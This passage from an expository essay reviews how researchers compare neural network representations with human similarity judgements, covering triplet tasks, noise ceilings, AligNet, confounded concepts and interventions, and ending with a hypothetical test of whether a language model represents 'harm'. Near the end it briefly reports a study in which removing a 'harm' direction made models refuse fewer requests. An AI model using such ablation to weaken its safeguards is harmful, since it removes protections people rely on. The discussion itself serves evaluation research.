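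Researchers who model human similarity judgements can reply that Goodman considers similarity perfectly definite once the context is fixed. They fix the task, the items and the instructions, and average over many people. The results are regular enough to predict, as the accuracy figures below show. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky found that distances can match human judgements very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions, according to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026). This justifies using the judgements as a target, but a model that matches them agrees with the average participant in one task, and may not agree with people who compare the same items for another purpose.

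### Three ways to collect judgements

| Task | What participants do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Rate how similar two items are on a scale | Every pair gets a number | People may use the scale differently |
| Arrangement | Place images on a screen so that similar ones are close together | One screen covers many pairs at once | A screen has only two dimensions |
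| Odd-one-out triplets | Pick the item least like the other two | There is no scale to interpret | The choices give only an order, and the number of triplets is huge |

In the triplet task, the third item provides context. Someone who sees a dolphin, a shark and a cow may group the dolphin with the shark because both live in the sea. If a lizard replaces the shark, the same person may group the dolphin with the cow because both are mammals. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) defines the similarity of two items as the probability that people group them together, averaged over all third items. This definition makes similarity symmetric, so it can't capture Tversky's asymmetries.

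The largest collection of this kind uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that have a common English name, such as "candelabra". These form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, equal to 0.44 per cent of the possible triplets.

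### What triplets determine

Each odd-one-out choice gives two comparisons between distances. If people pick the dolphin from a cat, a tiger and a dolphin, the distance from cat to tiger must be shorter than each of the other two. The choice doesn't show which of those two is longer, and it never directly compares two pairs with no item in common. Model B in the first section's four-animal example gets such a comparison wrong, but its distances still give the right odd one out in all four possible triplets.

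With many items, the comparisons constrain each other. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* extends the earlier result from the full order of distances to triplets. As the number of items grows, triplets can also fix the layout up to scale, rotation, reflection and shift. A finite set of items never fixes it exactly. For n points spread at random over a cube, *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) notes that at least one point can move by roughly 1/n² without changing any comparison.

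Several results indicate how many comparisons or dimensions this takes for n items in d dimensions.

- Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, prove that a number of noisy comparisons proportional to dn log n is enough to predict new ones well.
- In the experiments of *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019), no algorithm recovered the positions better than a random starting arrangement on most datasets when it had fewer than about half of nd log n triplets.
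- If researchers can choose the comparisons, *Some theory for ordinal embedding* shows that any number growing faster than n is eventually enough.
- Satisfying every comparison exactly can take about n/2 dimensions in the worst case, as Chatziafratis and Indyk prove. For 1,854 objects, that would be 927.

Mahner and colleagues needed 68 dimensions for the human data. With 68 dimensions and 1,854 objects, nd log n is about 950,000, using natural logarithms. The THINGS collection has about five times as many choices, so covering less than half a per cent of the triplets is a less serious weakness than it sounds. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out the constant and human answers are noisy.

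The noise can even help us measure distances. If we know how the probability of an answer depends on the difference between two squared distances, we can work out that difference from how often people disagree. For example, if the relation is the logistic curve, a difference of 1 means that 73 per cent of people give the more common answer, and a difference of 2 means that 88 per cent do. The differences alone don't tell us the squared distances, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the differences unchanged, but Jain and colleagues show that the limit on the number of dimensions determines this constant. The method works only if the assumed curve is right.

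The assumed space also has to be right. People reliably say that red is more like blue than like a bird. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* points out that placing the three words in Euclidean space forces us to say how much farther the bird is from red, for example ten times as far as blue is, although nobody has made that judgement.

Both assumptions affect the "human embedding" that many studies use as a target. Mahner and colleagues fitted it with a method called VICE, which gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists, and the softmax function turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent that people will group each pair together. The embedding captures 91 per cent of the variation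 in similarity that isn't noise. People's choices are direct evidence for the order of the embedding's distances, but the sizes of those distances depend on the softmax.

### Odd-one-out accuracy and its ceiling

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, score a model on the same task. They calculate the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs in a triplet and take the image outside the most similar pair as the model's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which the model's choice matches the human choice, and random guessing would score one third.

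No model can reach 100 per cent, because people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. If people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent on a triplet, the best possible prediction is right 60 per cent of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of this best result over triplets. From 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, the creators of the dataset put it at 67.2 per cent, give or take one point. (An estimate from the share of the most common answer will be slightly high. Even if everyone chose at random, the most common of 25 answers would have a share of about 43 per cent on average.)

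An accuracy of 60 per cent is therefore better than it seems. The right-hand column of the table rescales the scores so that guessing is 0 and the ceiling is 100.

| Source of the similarities | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion image generators, best layer | 43–45% | 29–36 |
| Best vision models, after a learned linear map | 60–61.5% | 79–83 |
| VICE, fitted to the human choices | about 64% | 90 |
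| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 100 |

Linhardt and colleagues tested image generators trained on billions of captioned pictures. The generators' distances matched human judgements only about as well as those of networks trained without labels on ImageNet, a far smaller dataset. A model can therefore draw an object convincingly without having distances that closely match human judgements.

### What brings vision models closer to people

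In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a large collection of pretrained vision models and found almost no correlation (0.10) between accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs and odd-one-out accuracy. To find out why, they compared networks that differed in only one respect. Changing the training objective changed odd-one-out accuracy substantially, while changing the architecture or the size of the network made little difference. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned by pushing different images apart matched people better than those that only pulled versions of the same image together, although the second group classified ImageNet more accurately.

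Training data also mattered. Models trained on captioned images, or on a private Google collection of about three billion labelled images, matched human judgements most closely after a linear map adjusted their distances. This evidence is less clear because these models differed from the others in several ways.

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the linear map to human choices about some objects and tested it on triplets of other objects. This is metric learning with human judgements in place of class labels. The map raised the scores considerably and also improved the match, measured by RSA, with two sets of judgements from arrangement tasks that they had not used for fitting. The vectors must therefore have contained much of the information that people use, but the original distances weighted it wrongly. A paper that reports only the score after such a map shows what one can extract from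 the model, but it doesn't show that the model's own distances match people's.

Models represented animals and food well but still did worse on objects related to sport or royalty. The best models scored within 1.5 points of each other although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone will close the gap with human judgements.

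### Training models on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) later tried to close the gap by changing the models themselves. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, they suspected that vision models handle fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. One standard model placed lizards near plants and fruit that had a similar texture, colour or background. Their training method, AligNet, has three steps.

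1. Fit a linear map (plus a shift) to a large vision model so that it reproduces the THINGS choices and how divided people were about them. This "teacher" reached 61.7 per cent on held-out data.
2. Group ImageNet photographs by their positions in the teacher's space, draw triplets from the groups, and record the teacher's probability for each answer.
3. Fine-tune other vision models until their own similarities give nearly the same probabilities.

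They also collected a new set of human choices, called Levels, that separates broad distinctions from fine ones. Another set of triplets tests whether two images belong to the same category.

| Type of triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89.2% |

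On broad categories, the weakest model scored barely above chance before training. After training, every model's score exceeded the agreement among people. Each score measures how often the model agrees with the majority choice, so exceeding the agreement among people doesn't make a model a better judge than they are. If people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent on every triplet, two people would agree only 54 per cent of the time, but a model that always chose the majority's answer would score 100 per cent.

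The models also became uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The changes also helped on tasks that did not involve similarity judgements. When a classifier had only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. Accuracy also rose for every model when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that image classifiers usually misclassify. Human-like distances can therefore have practical value, at least for this method and these tasks.

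The benefit of alignment may not extend to everything people do with concepts. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested models aligned by three earlier methods. None of the methods consistently improved predictions of how people learn new categories, and one made them worse.

### The same score for different reasons

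Given a carrot, an orange pepper and a hammer, a person may choose the hammer as the odd one out because it isn't food, while a network may choose it because it isn't orange. Mahner and colleagues investigated how often such differences lie behind an apparent match. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, and fitted an embedding to them with the same method they used for the human choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68.

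RSA gave a correlation of 0.55 between the two similarity tables, which would normally count as moderate agreement. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension. They classified most human dimensions as semantic, such as "food" or "technology". The network's dimensions were more often visual, such as "round" or "green", or a mixture of visual and semantic. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

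Even dimensions that appeared to match between people and the network, the best of which had a correlation of about 0.8, differed in content. On the dimension for animals, the network gave some animals very low values and gave high values to cages and wire mesh. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which ones drove each choice, and found that people and the network often chose the same image because of different dimensions. Such a network would fail on items that separate animals from their usual surroundings, which is another example of the problem of confounded items.

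The labels "visual" and "semantic" are partly a matter of opinion, and the raters agreed on 82 per cent of them. The fitting method also favours dimensions that people can name, because it describes each object with only a few non-negative values, so a nameable dimension doesn't prove that the network computes anything that simple. But the method was the same for people and networks, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

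### Letting the distance change with the context

An embedding gives each image one position, so the distance between two images never changes. Born and colleagues built a model in which that distance can change with context. One of their triplets was a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without further context, the model chose the dog as the odd one out, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. Given a picture of a deer as context, both people and the model chose the canoe.

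The model calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as xᵢᵀA꜀xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' vectors after a learned linear map and scaling to length 1. A small network produces the matrix A꜀ from the context image. This is close to the Mahalanobis distance, but the matrix of weights changes with the context, much as Nosofsky proposed. Born and colleagues compared this model with the original vision model and with a version that had only the learned map. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy on held-out trials, including for models that AligNet had already adjusted.

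| Vision model | Original distances | With learned map | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 7 to 10 points in every case, far more than statistical error could explain. But the design of the test may account for part of the gain. Participants saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two images with one that the participant had not picked and counted the third as the odd one out, although participants never chose an odd one out themselves. A model that receives the query can therefore do well by choosing the image least like it, even if the query does not change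 the model's similarities among the three images. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may introduce regularities of this kind, but the two models used for comparison never receive the query. A rule that picks the image farthest from the query would be a fairer baseline.

### How far tests of human alignment agree

A model that does well on one test of similarity to people may do badly on another. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 such measures. Most came from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares models with brain recordings and people's performance at recognising objects. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. In a smaller set of 42 models, odd-one-out accuracy was more closely related to measures of the first stage of visual processing in the brain than to other tests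 of behaviour, which is surprising for a task that seems to depend on meaning.

Demircan and colleagues used a task in which people apply their concepts. In one experiment, 91 people learned by trial and error which objects each of two cartoon dinosaurs liked. In the other, 82 people learned which objects earned more points. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related an object was. The researchers trained simple linear models on the representations of 86 networks, gave these models the same trials, and measured how well the models predicted people's choices. They correlated these results with the networks' scores on other tests.

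| Other test | Correlation with the learning tasks |
|---|---|
| THINGS triplets, after a learned linear map | 0.61 |
| THINGS triplets, original distances | 0.54 |
| Ratings of pairs of images | 0.35 |
| Fine visual comparisons between two images | none found |
| Attention to the same parts of an image as people (ClickMe) | −0.48 |

The highest correlations are the least surprising, because the learning tasks used THINGS images and their hidden rules came from an embedding of the THINGS choices. At the other extreme, networks that relied on the same parts of an image as people tended to be worse at predicting what people learned. Larger networks predicted learning better (a correlation of 0.48), but size made no difference to odd-one-out accuracy in the 2022 study. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a claim that a model is "aligned with humans" is incomplete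 unless it names the task.

### Language models' ratings and their internal distances

Researchers can measure similarity in a language model by asking it how similar two things are, or by calculating the distance between its internal vectors for them. Many recent studies ask the model, partly because companies often don't give access to the vectors. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gives another reason. Nobody has a general method for finding which parts of a model contain its knowledge of meaning, so comparing internal vectors across models may not be fair.

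In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rate the similarity of pairs of 67 common words from 0 to 100. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare these ratings with those of eight people. They also repeated the task with pictures. GPT-4o matched the group average most closely, but every model matched individual people only moderately at best.

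That result is less damaging than it sounds. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, even a perfect model of what they have in common would correlate with each of them at only √0.5, or 0.71. A more revealing failure is that a model did not reproduce the differences between people when it was run many times with a different name and title for each simulated participant.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), 20 people and five language models rated 766 words on properties such as causality. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were all significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5 was. Model size explained about 16 per cent of the variation in similarity, but five models, four of them from OpenAI, are weak evidence about size in general. Much stronger models have since replaced all five.

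The way agreement is measured can also change the conclusion. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found relatively strong agreement between people and models when it compared their judgements directly. When it used RSA, that agreement was substantially weaker, and weaker than the agreement among people.

Researchers can also fit an embedding to a language model's stated choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues did this for ChatGPT-3.5 and a Google model that also accepts images, using the 1,854 THINGS objects. The resulting 66 dimensions were easy to interpret and matched the human ones well. But they summarise the models' answers, which may follow a different pattern from the distances between the models' internal vectors. A model could give such answers because it has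 learned how people write about objects.

Direct tests of embedding distances give less favourable results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared 500 pairs of language-model responses. The similarity of the responses' embeddings had a correlation of 0.417 with people's judgements of similarity in meaning. How good that is depends on how well the judges agreed with each other. People's overall impression of similarity also depended partly on form, such as layout, so asking people only "how similar are these?" mixes form with meaning. Someone who uses embeddings to group documents by meaning should therefore ask people about meaning specifically and test the embedding distances directly, even if a chat model from the same company gives very human-like ratings.

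## Judging whether a model has the intended concept

A model whose distances match people's judgements may still lack the concept people have, or the one its designers intended. This matters when, for example, designers train a model to avoid harm and rely on it to recognise harm in cases nobody has tested.

What it takes to have a concept is a matter of dispute. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, adopt a practical standard from neuroscience. A pattern of activity represents something if one can reliably read that content from it, and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Matching distances bear only on the first condition. To get from them to a shared concept, we need four premises:

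- The target captures the concept and not something else that affects people's judgements.
- The match extends to items outside the test.
- No other concept that the model could plausibly have learned would match as well.
- The model's behaviour depends on the representation that we measured.

Earlier sections dealt with the target and the choice of items. The premises about rival concepts and behaviour need tests of their own.

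### Why a high overall score is weak evidence

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes how a network might learn a feature that correlates with a concept instead of the concept itself. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could therefore separate pets from wild animals by the traces that cameras leave in pictures.

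Suppose we test such a network on 100 odd-one-out triplets, and the intended concept and the camera substitute give the same answer on 80 of them. The network gets those 80 right, along with 5 of the other 20. It scores 85 per cent, only 5 points more than a network that used only the camera would. Another network might also score 85 per cent because it has the intended concept but makes random mistakes.

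| Network | Right where both give the same answer (of 80) | Right where they differ (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept with random mistakes | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Mostly the substitute | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Only the substitute | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Guessing would get about 7 of the 20 right, so the network's score of 5 is no evidence that it has the intended concept in the cases that matter.

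Correlations have the same weakness. Suppose the model's distances and the substitute's distances each have a correlation of 0.9 with the concept's. The correlation between the model's and the substitute's can then be anything from 0.62 to 1, so the model's distances may be exactly the substitute's. It therefore helps to report each plausible substitute's score alongside the model's.

### Testing the concept against its rivals

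A better test concentrates on the cases where the explanations differ.

1. Write down the intended concept and its likeliest rivals, precisely enough that each gives an answer for every item.
2. Choose items on which the answers differ.
3. Compare the model's distances with each set of answers on those items alone.
4. Alter the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the concept predicts.

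To test for the concept of pets, a suitable triplet would be a phone picture of a cat and professional pictures of a dog and a wolf. The wolf is the odd one out if the network groups the pictures by whether the animal is a pet, and the cat is the odd one out if it groups them by type of camera.

Golan and colleagues automated the search for images on which two models disagree. They took pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits and scored an image highly only if one network was confident that it showed, say, a 7 and not a 3, while the other was confident that it showed a 3 and not a 7. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise this score. People's answers to the resulting image cannot agree with both networks, so they must be evidence against at least one.

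Thirty people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Many of the images that two conventional classifiers labeled differently didn't look like any digit, which counted against both classifiers. The model that best predicted people's answers had learned what each digit looks like, not just how to tell the digits apart, but it didn't fully explain the answers. A concept can therefore describe what a model has learned better than one alternative does and still be the wrong description.

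Golan and colleagues compared classifications, but one can search for triplets in the same way. The items can also be natural. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention work in their survey that picks the most divisive examples from large natural collections. They recommend using both natural and controlled items, because natural ones often confound features and very simple ones may not engage the same processes. They also cite a study in which the same neurons in BERT seemed to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of historical events on another.

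Looking only for examples that fit the concept is a much weaker test. Mahner and colleagues used three methods to check what the dimensions of an image network meant: they mapped which parts of a picture mattered, generated pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results largely agreed with the labels people had given the dimensions. They found the problem with the "animal" dimension, which also gave high values to cages and wire mesh, only when they looked for pictures on which the network and people differed.

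### Concepts that barely affect the distances

A model can also fail a test of distances and still have the concept. Suppose a network adds a vector c to its representation of every pet and a vector r, perpendicular to c, to its representation of every phone picture. If nothing else differs, the cat and the dog in the triplet above are |r| apart, and the dog and the wolf are |c| apart. Whenever r is longer than c, the difference in camera puts the dog farther from the cat than from the wolf, even if the network's last layer uses only c.

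Lampinen and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch is common, because training tends to give simple features more weight in a representation than complex ones. Their main evidence comes from experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to produce two outputs from 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy output repeated one of the inputs, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four others was odd. After training, the network produced both outputs perfectly on new inputs.

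In the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but the hard feature was not visible. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy output right, but its accuracy on the hard output fell to chance.

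In an RSA comparison of networks trained on different tasks, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to each other.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If the two features are uncorrelated and we ignore the rest of the variance, a network with both features has a linear CKA of 50/√(50² + 5²), or 0.995, with a network that has only the easy feature. Its linear CKA with a network that has only the hard feature is 5/√(50² + 5²), or 0.10, even though the first network computes both features equally reliably.

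If the intended concept is complex and its substitute is simple, a model that has both can look almost identical to one that has only the substitute. This may well be true of "harm" and its simpler substitute, "alarming words".

The experiments point to two causes. Networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. There are also more ways to compute a complex feature. For example, a network can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These methods produce different distances, so networks that compute the same thing can look different. When the researchers trained the complex feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap between the features disappeared.

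The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With one common training algorithm, randomly switching off some neurons during training led to a slight bias towards the hard feature. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming it always has the same direction.

Changing the distance measure doesn't easily solve the problem either. Cosine distances gave similar results to Euclidean ones. Giving every direction equal weight would bring out the hard feature, but it would also amplify noise, because only two dimensions of that layer affect the network's outputs.

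The problem also affects noise ceilings for comparisons with brains. Researchers often base these ceilings on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If people compute a complex feature in incompatible ways, a model could reach the ceiling without having that feature. In one of the experiments, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones.

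Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step of the calculation is correct, but no one without the key can read the data. A system can therefore use information systematically without representing it in a readable way. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason brains and neural networks use more readable formats.

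They object to claims that analysing representations gives a complete account of a model, since an analysis can find some features the model uses and miss others. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect. They do not conclude that such analysis is useless, because the easy feature that stood out in their networks did influence the outputs, and the networks looked alike because they shared part of their computation. Strong features also affect later learning. When a new classifier could use either feature to predict a label, and both were highly reliable, it relied mostly on the easy one.

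These networks were small and their tasks artificial, so the figures of 50 and 5 per cent may not apply to large models. But one clear case is enough to show that weak influence on the distances doesn't mean weak influence on behaviour. When a model fails the distance test, evaluators should therefore also test its answers on the same items.

### Altering the representation

Interventions test whether a model uses what researchers have found in its representation. In the experiments with easy and hard features, the researchers calculated the average difference between representations with a feature present and with it absent. They then added this difference to each input's representation or subtracted it. Changing the easy feature reversed the easy output for every input and did not affect the hard output. The same method worked for the hard feature, unless the change was extremely large.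 Reversing the hard output took a smaller change because the hard feature accounted for less of the variance.

The same method can separate a concept from its rival only if the examples are balanced. Suppose 90 per cent of the pets and 10 per cent of the wild animals were photographed with phones. The average difference between pets and wild animals is then c + 0.8r. Adding this mixture could change the network's answers even if the network uses only the camera. If phone pictures make up the same share of both groups, r cancels out and the difference is c. One can then change c and r separately. If the network uses the intended concept, only changes to c should affect whether it treats an animal as a pet.

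Lampinen and colleagues point out two limits of intervening on a model's features. Researchers can alter only the features they have already found, usually with methods that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the behaviour, making one mechanism look like the only one. Small changes are therefore more informative than large ones, and a successful intervention shows that a feature matters, but not that it is the only thing that does.

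### The case for comparing representations anyway

Muttenthaler and colleagues accept in their survey that similar representations are neither sufficient nor necessary for similar outputs. They argue that representations are still worth studying because a system's existing representations constrain what it will learn next, and its outputs shape its representations in turn. A mismatch in representations can therefore help researchers find out why two systems behave differently.

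In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist watching the same experiment. The alchemist would learn little from it because the two organise the world so differently.

In this theory, a teacher describes the position of a new object through triplets such as "closer to the cat than to the ship", and the student's own representation reverses a share ε of these comparisons. The number of triplets needed is proportional to 1/(1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). A student with ε = 0.1 needs 1.9 times as many triplets as a perfectly matched one, and a student with ε = 0.4 needs 34 times as many. At ε = 0.9 the factor is 1.9 again, because a student who is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship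 between agreement and learning, with the worst learning at a medium level of agreement.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements. Models with very high or very low agreement with people were better at learning new categories from a few examples than models in between. Agreement explained about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from one example per category. The table shows accuracy on three difficult sets of images for the five models with the highest, most average and lowest agreement.

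| Agreement with people | Photographs that fool most models | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The benefit of high agreement is clearer than the reason for the U-shape. The theory predicts an upturn only when a model reverses more than half of people's comparisons, but a model whose distances are unrelated to people's should reverse about half. Models of the same type also tended to cluster. All the BEiT models, for example, had very low agreement and learned well from few examples, so something about their design may explain part of the upturn. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.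 They add that human representations may be the wrong target in fields such as protein folding, where people have poor intuitions.

These models differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that agreement caused the better performance. The AligNet experiments in the last section are stronger evidence of causation because they changed the models' distances and then measured the effect. But both results concern performance, and a model can perform better without having a particular concept.

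### Whether concepts form convex regions

Another argument for geometry concerns the shape of a concept rather than distances. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions in people's mental spaces. A region is convex if every point on the straight line between two members is also a member. This would help people learn from few examples, because knowing two members would tell them that everything in between also belongs. Invertible linear maps preserve convexity, so unlike cosine similarity, it doesn't depend on the choice of inner product.

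In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in two ways. To measure ordinary convexity, they took pairs of items that a model put in the same class, placed ten points on the line between them, and counted how many the model also put in that class. For the second measure, they linked each item to its ten nearest neighbours and checked whether the shortest path between two members of a class stayed within it. The second measure can follow a curved region, but its result may change under an invertible linear map.

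Models of images, speech, text, movement and blood cells all had far more convex classes than random labels would produce. Training a model further on the classes usually made them more convex. Models tended to recognise a class better after this training if it had been more convex beforehand, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounts for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in how well they recognised different classes.

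Convexity also can't show whether a model has learned the intended concept or a rival one. Tětková and colleagues define a classifier's regions by the model's own answers, and prove that in the last layer these regions are always convex in the ordinary sense, whatever the classes are. A network that sorted pets by camera would therefore still have a convex "pet" region in that layer.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the neighbour-based version of convexity with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, using three types of vision model. The two rose together in the first half of the networks, but were strongly negatively correlated in the late layers of models further trained on ImageNet classes. This further training raised convexity in the last layer of all six models, by 27 percentage points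 on average, while the change in odd-one-out accuracy ranged from −7.4 to +10.0 points. So two properties that researchers associate with human-like concepts can move in opposite directions, and neither can replace a test against rivals.

### A hypothetical test for "harm"

Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model has the concept of harm. The following test is hypothetical.

The company first has to decide what it means by harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a counterfactual definition, under which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, from a causal one, under which a decision harms her if it is a cause of harm. Suppose two people independently poison the same drink, and either dose alone would have killed the victim. She would have died even if one of them had not poisoned it, so the counterfactual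 definition counts neither as harming her, while a causal definition can count both. The company must choose a definition or leave such cases out, because otherwise the test has no right answer for them.

One likely rival is "contains alarming words". Four short texts can separate it from harm:

| Text | Harmful | Alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| A man stabs a stranger in the chest. | Yes | Yes |
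| A man persuades his diabetic sister to stop taking insulin. | Yes | No |
| A surgeon cuts open a patient's chest to repair her heart. | No | Yes |
| A nurse reminds a patient to take his insulin. | No | No |

In any three of these texts, the odd one out by harm differs from the odd one out by alarming wording. If we leave out the nurse, for example, the surgeon is the odd one out by harm and the insulin story is the odd one out by wording. But the two texts with alarming words are both about chests and the other two are both about insulin, so a model that failed might be grouping the texts by topic instead of wording. The company would need many sets of texts in which topic varies independently of harm and wording, and several people to confirm which texts are harmful.

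Another rival concept is "resembles requests that the model was trained to refuse". A harmless question about how doctors recognise poisoning might fit this description, while a request for help persuading someone to stop taking insulin might not. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that removing a "harm" direction from the representations of two language models made them refuse fewer requests. One would expect the same result if the direction represented this rival concept, so the result doesn't establish which of the two it represents.

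The company would therefore use balanced texts to find the direction for harm, remove it, and ask the model questions that don't involve refusing, such as whether the sister is likely to be worse off. It would do the same with the direction for alarming words. The combined results could support different conclusions.

| Distances follow | Removing the harm direction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
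| Harm | Spoils judgements of harm and little else | The model represents harm and uses it |
| Wording | Spoils judgements of harm and little else | The model uses harm, but wording dominates its distances |
| Harm | Changes nothing | The model doesn't use this direction, or has the same information elsewhere |
| Wording | Changes nothing | The model may lack the concept, or the company may have missed where it is |

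The last two rows don't settle whether the model has the intended concept, so we would have to judge by its answers to the unaltered texts. If those answers follow the wording, the model does not apply the intended concept, whatever its representation contains.

How much a perfect test result shows depends on the number of cases tested. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independently chosen cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below about 1 per cent. For a system that reviews a million actions, that could still mean up to about 10,000 mistakes. The estimate doesn't cover cases of a different kind, such as requests worded to get past the model.
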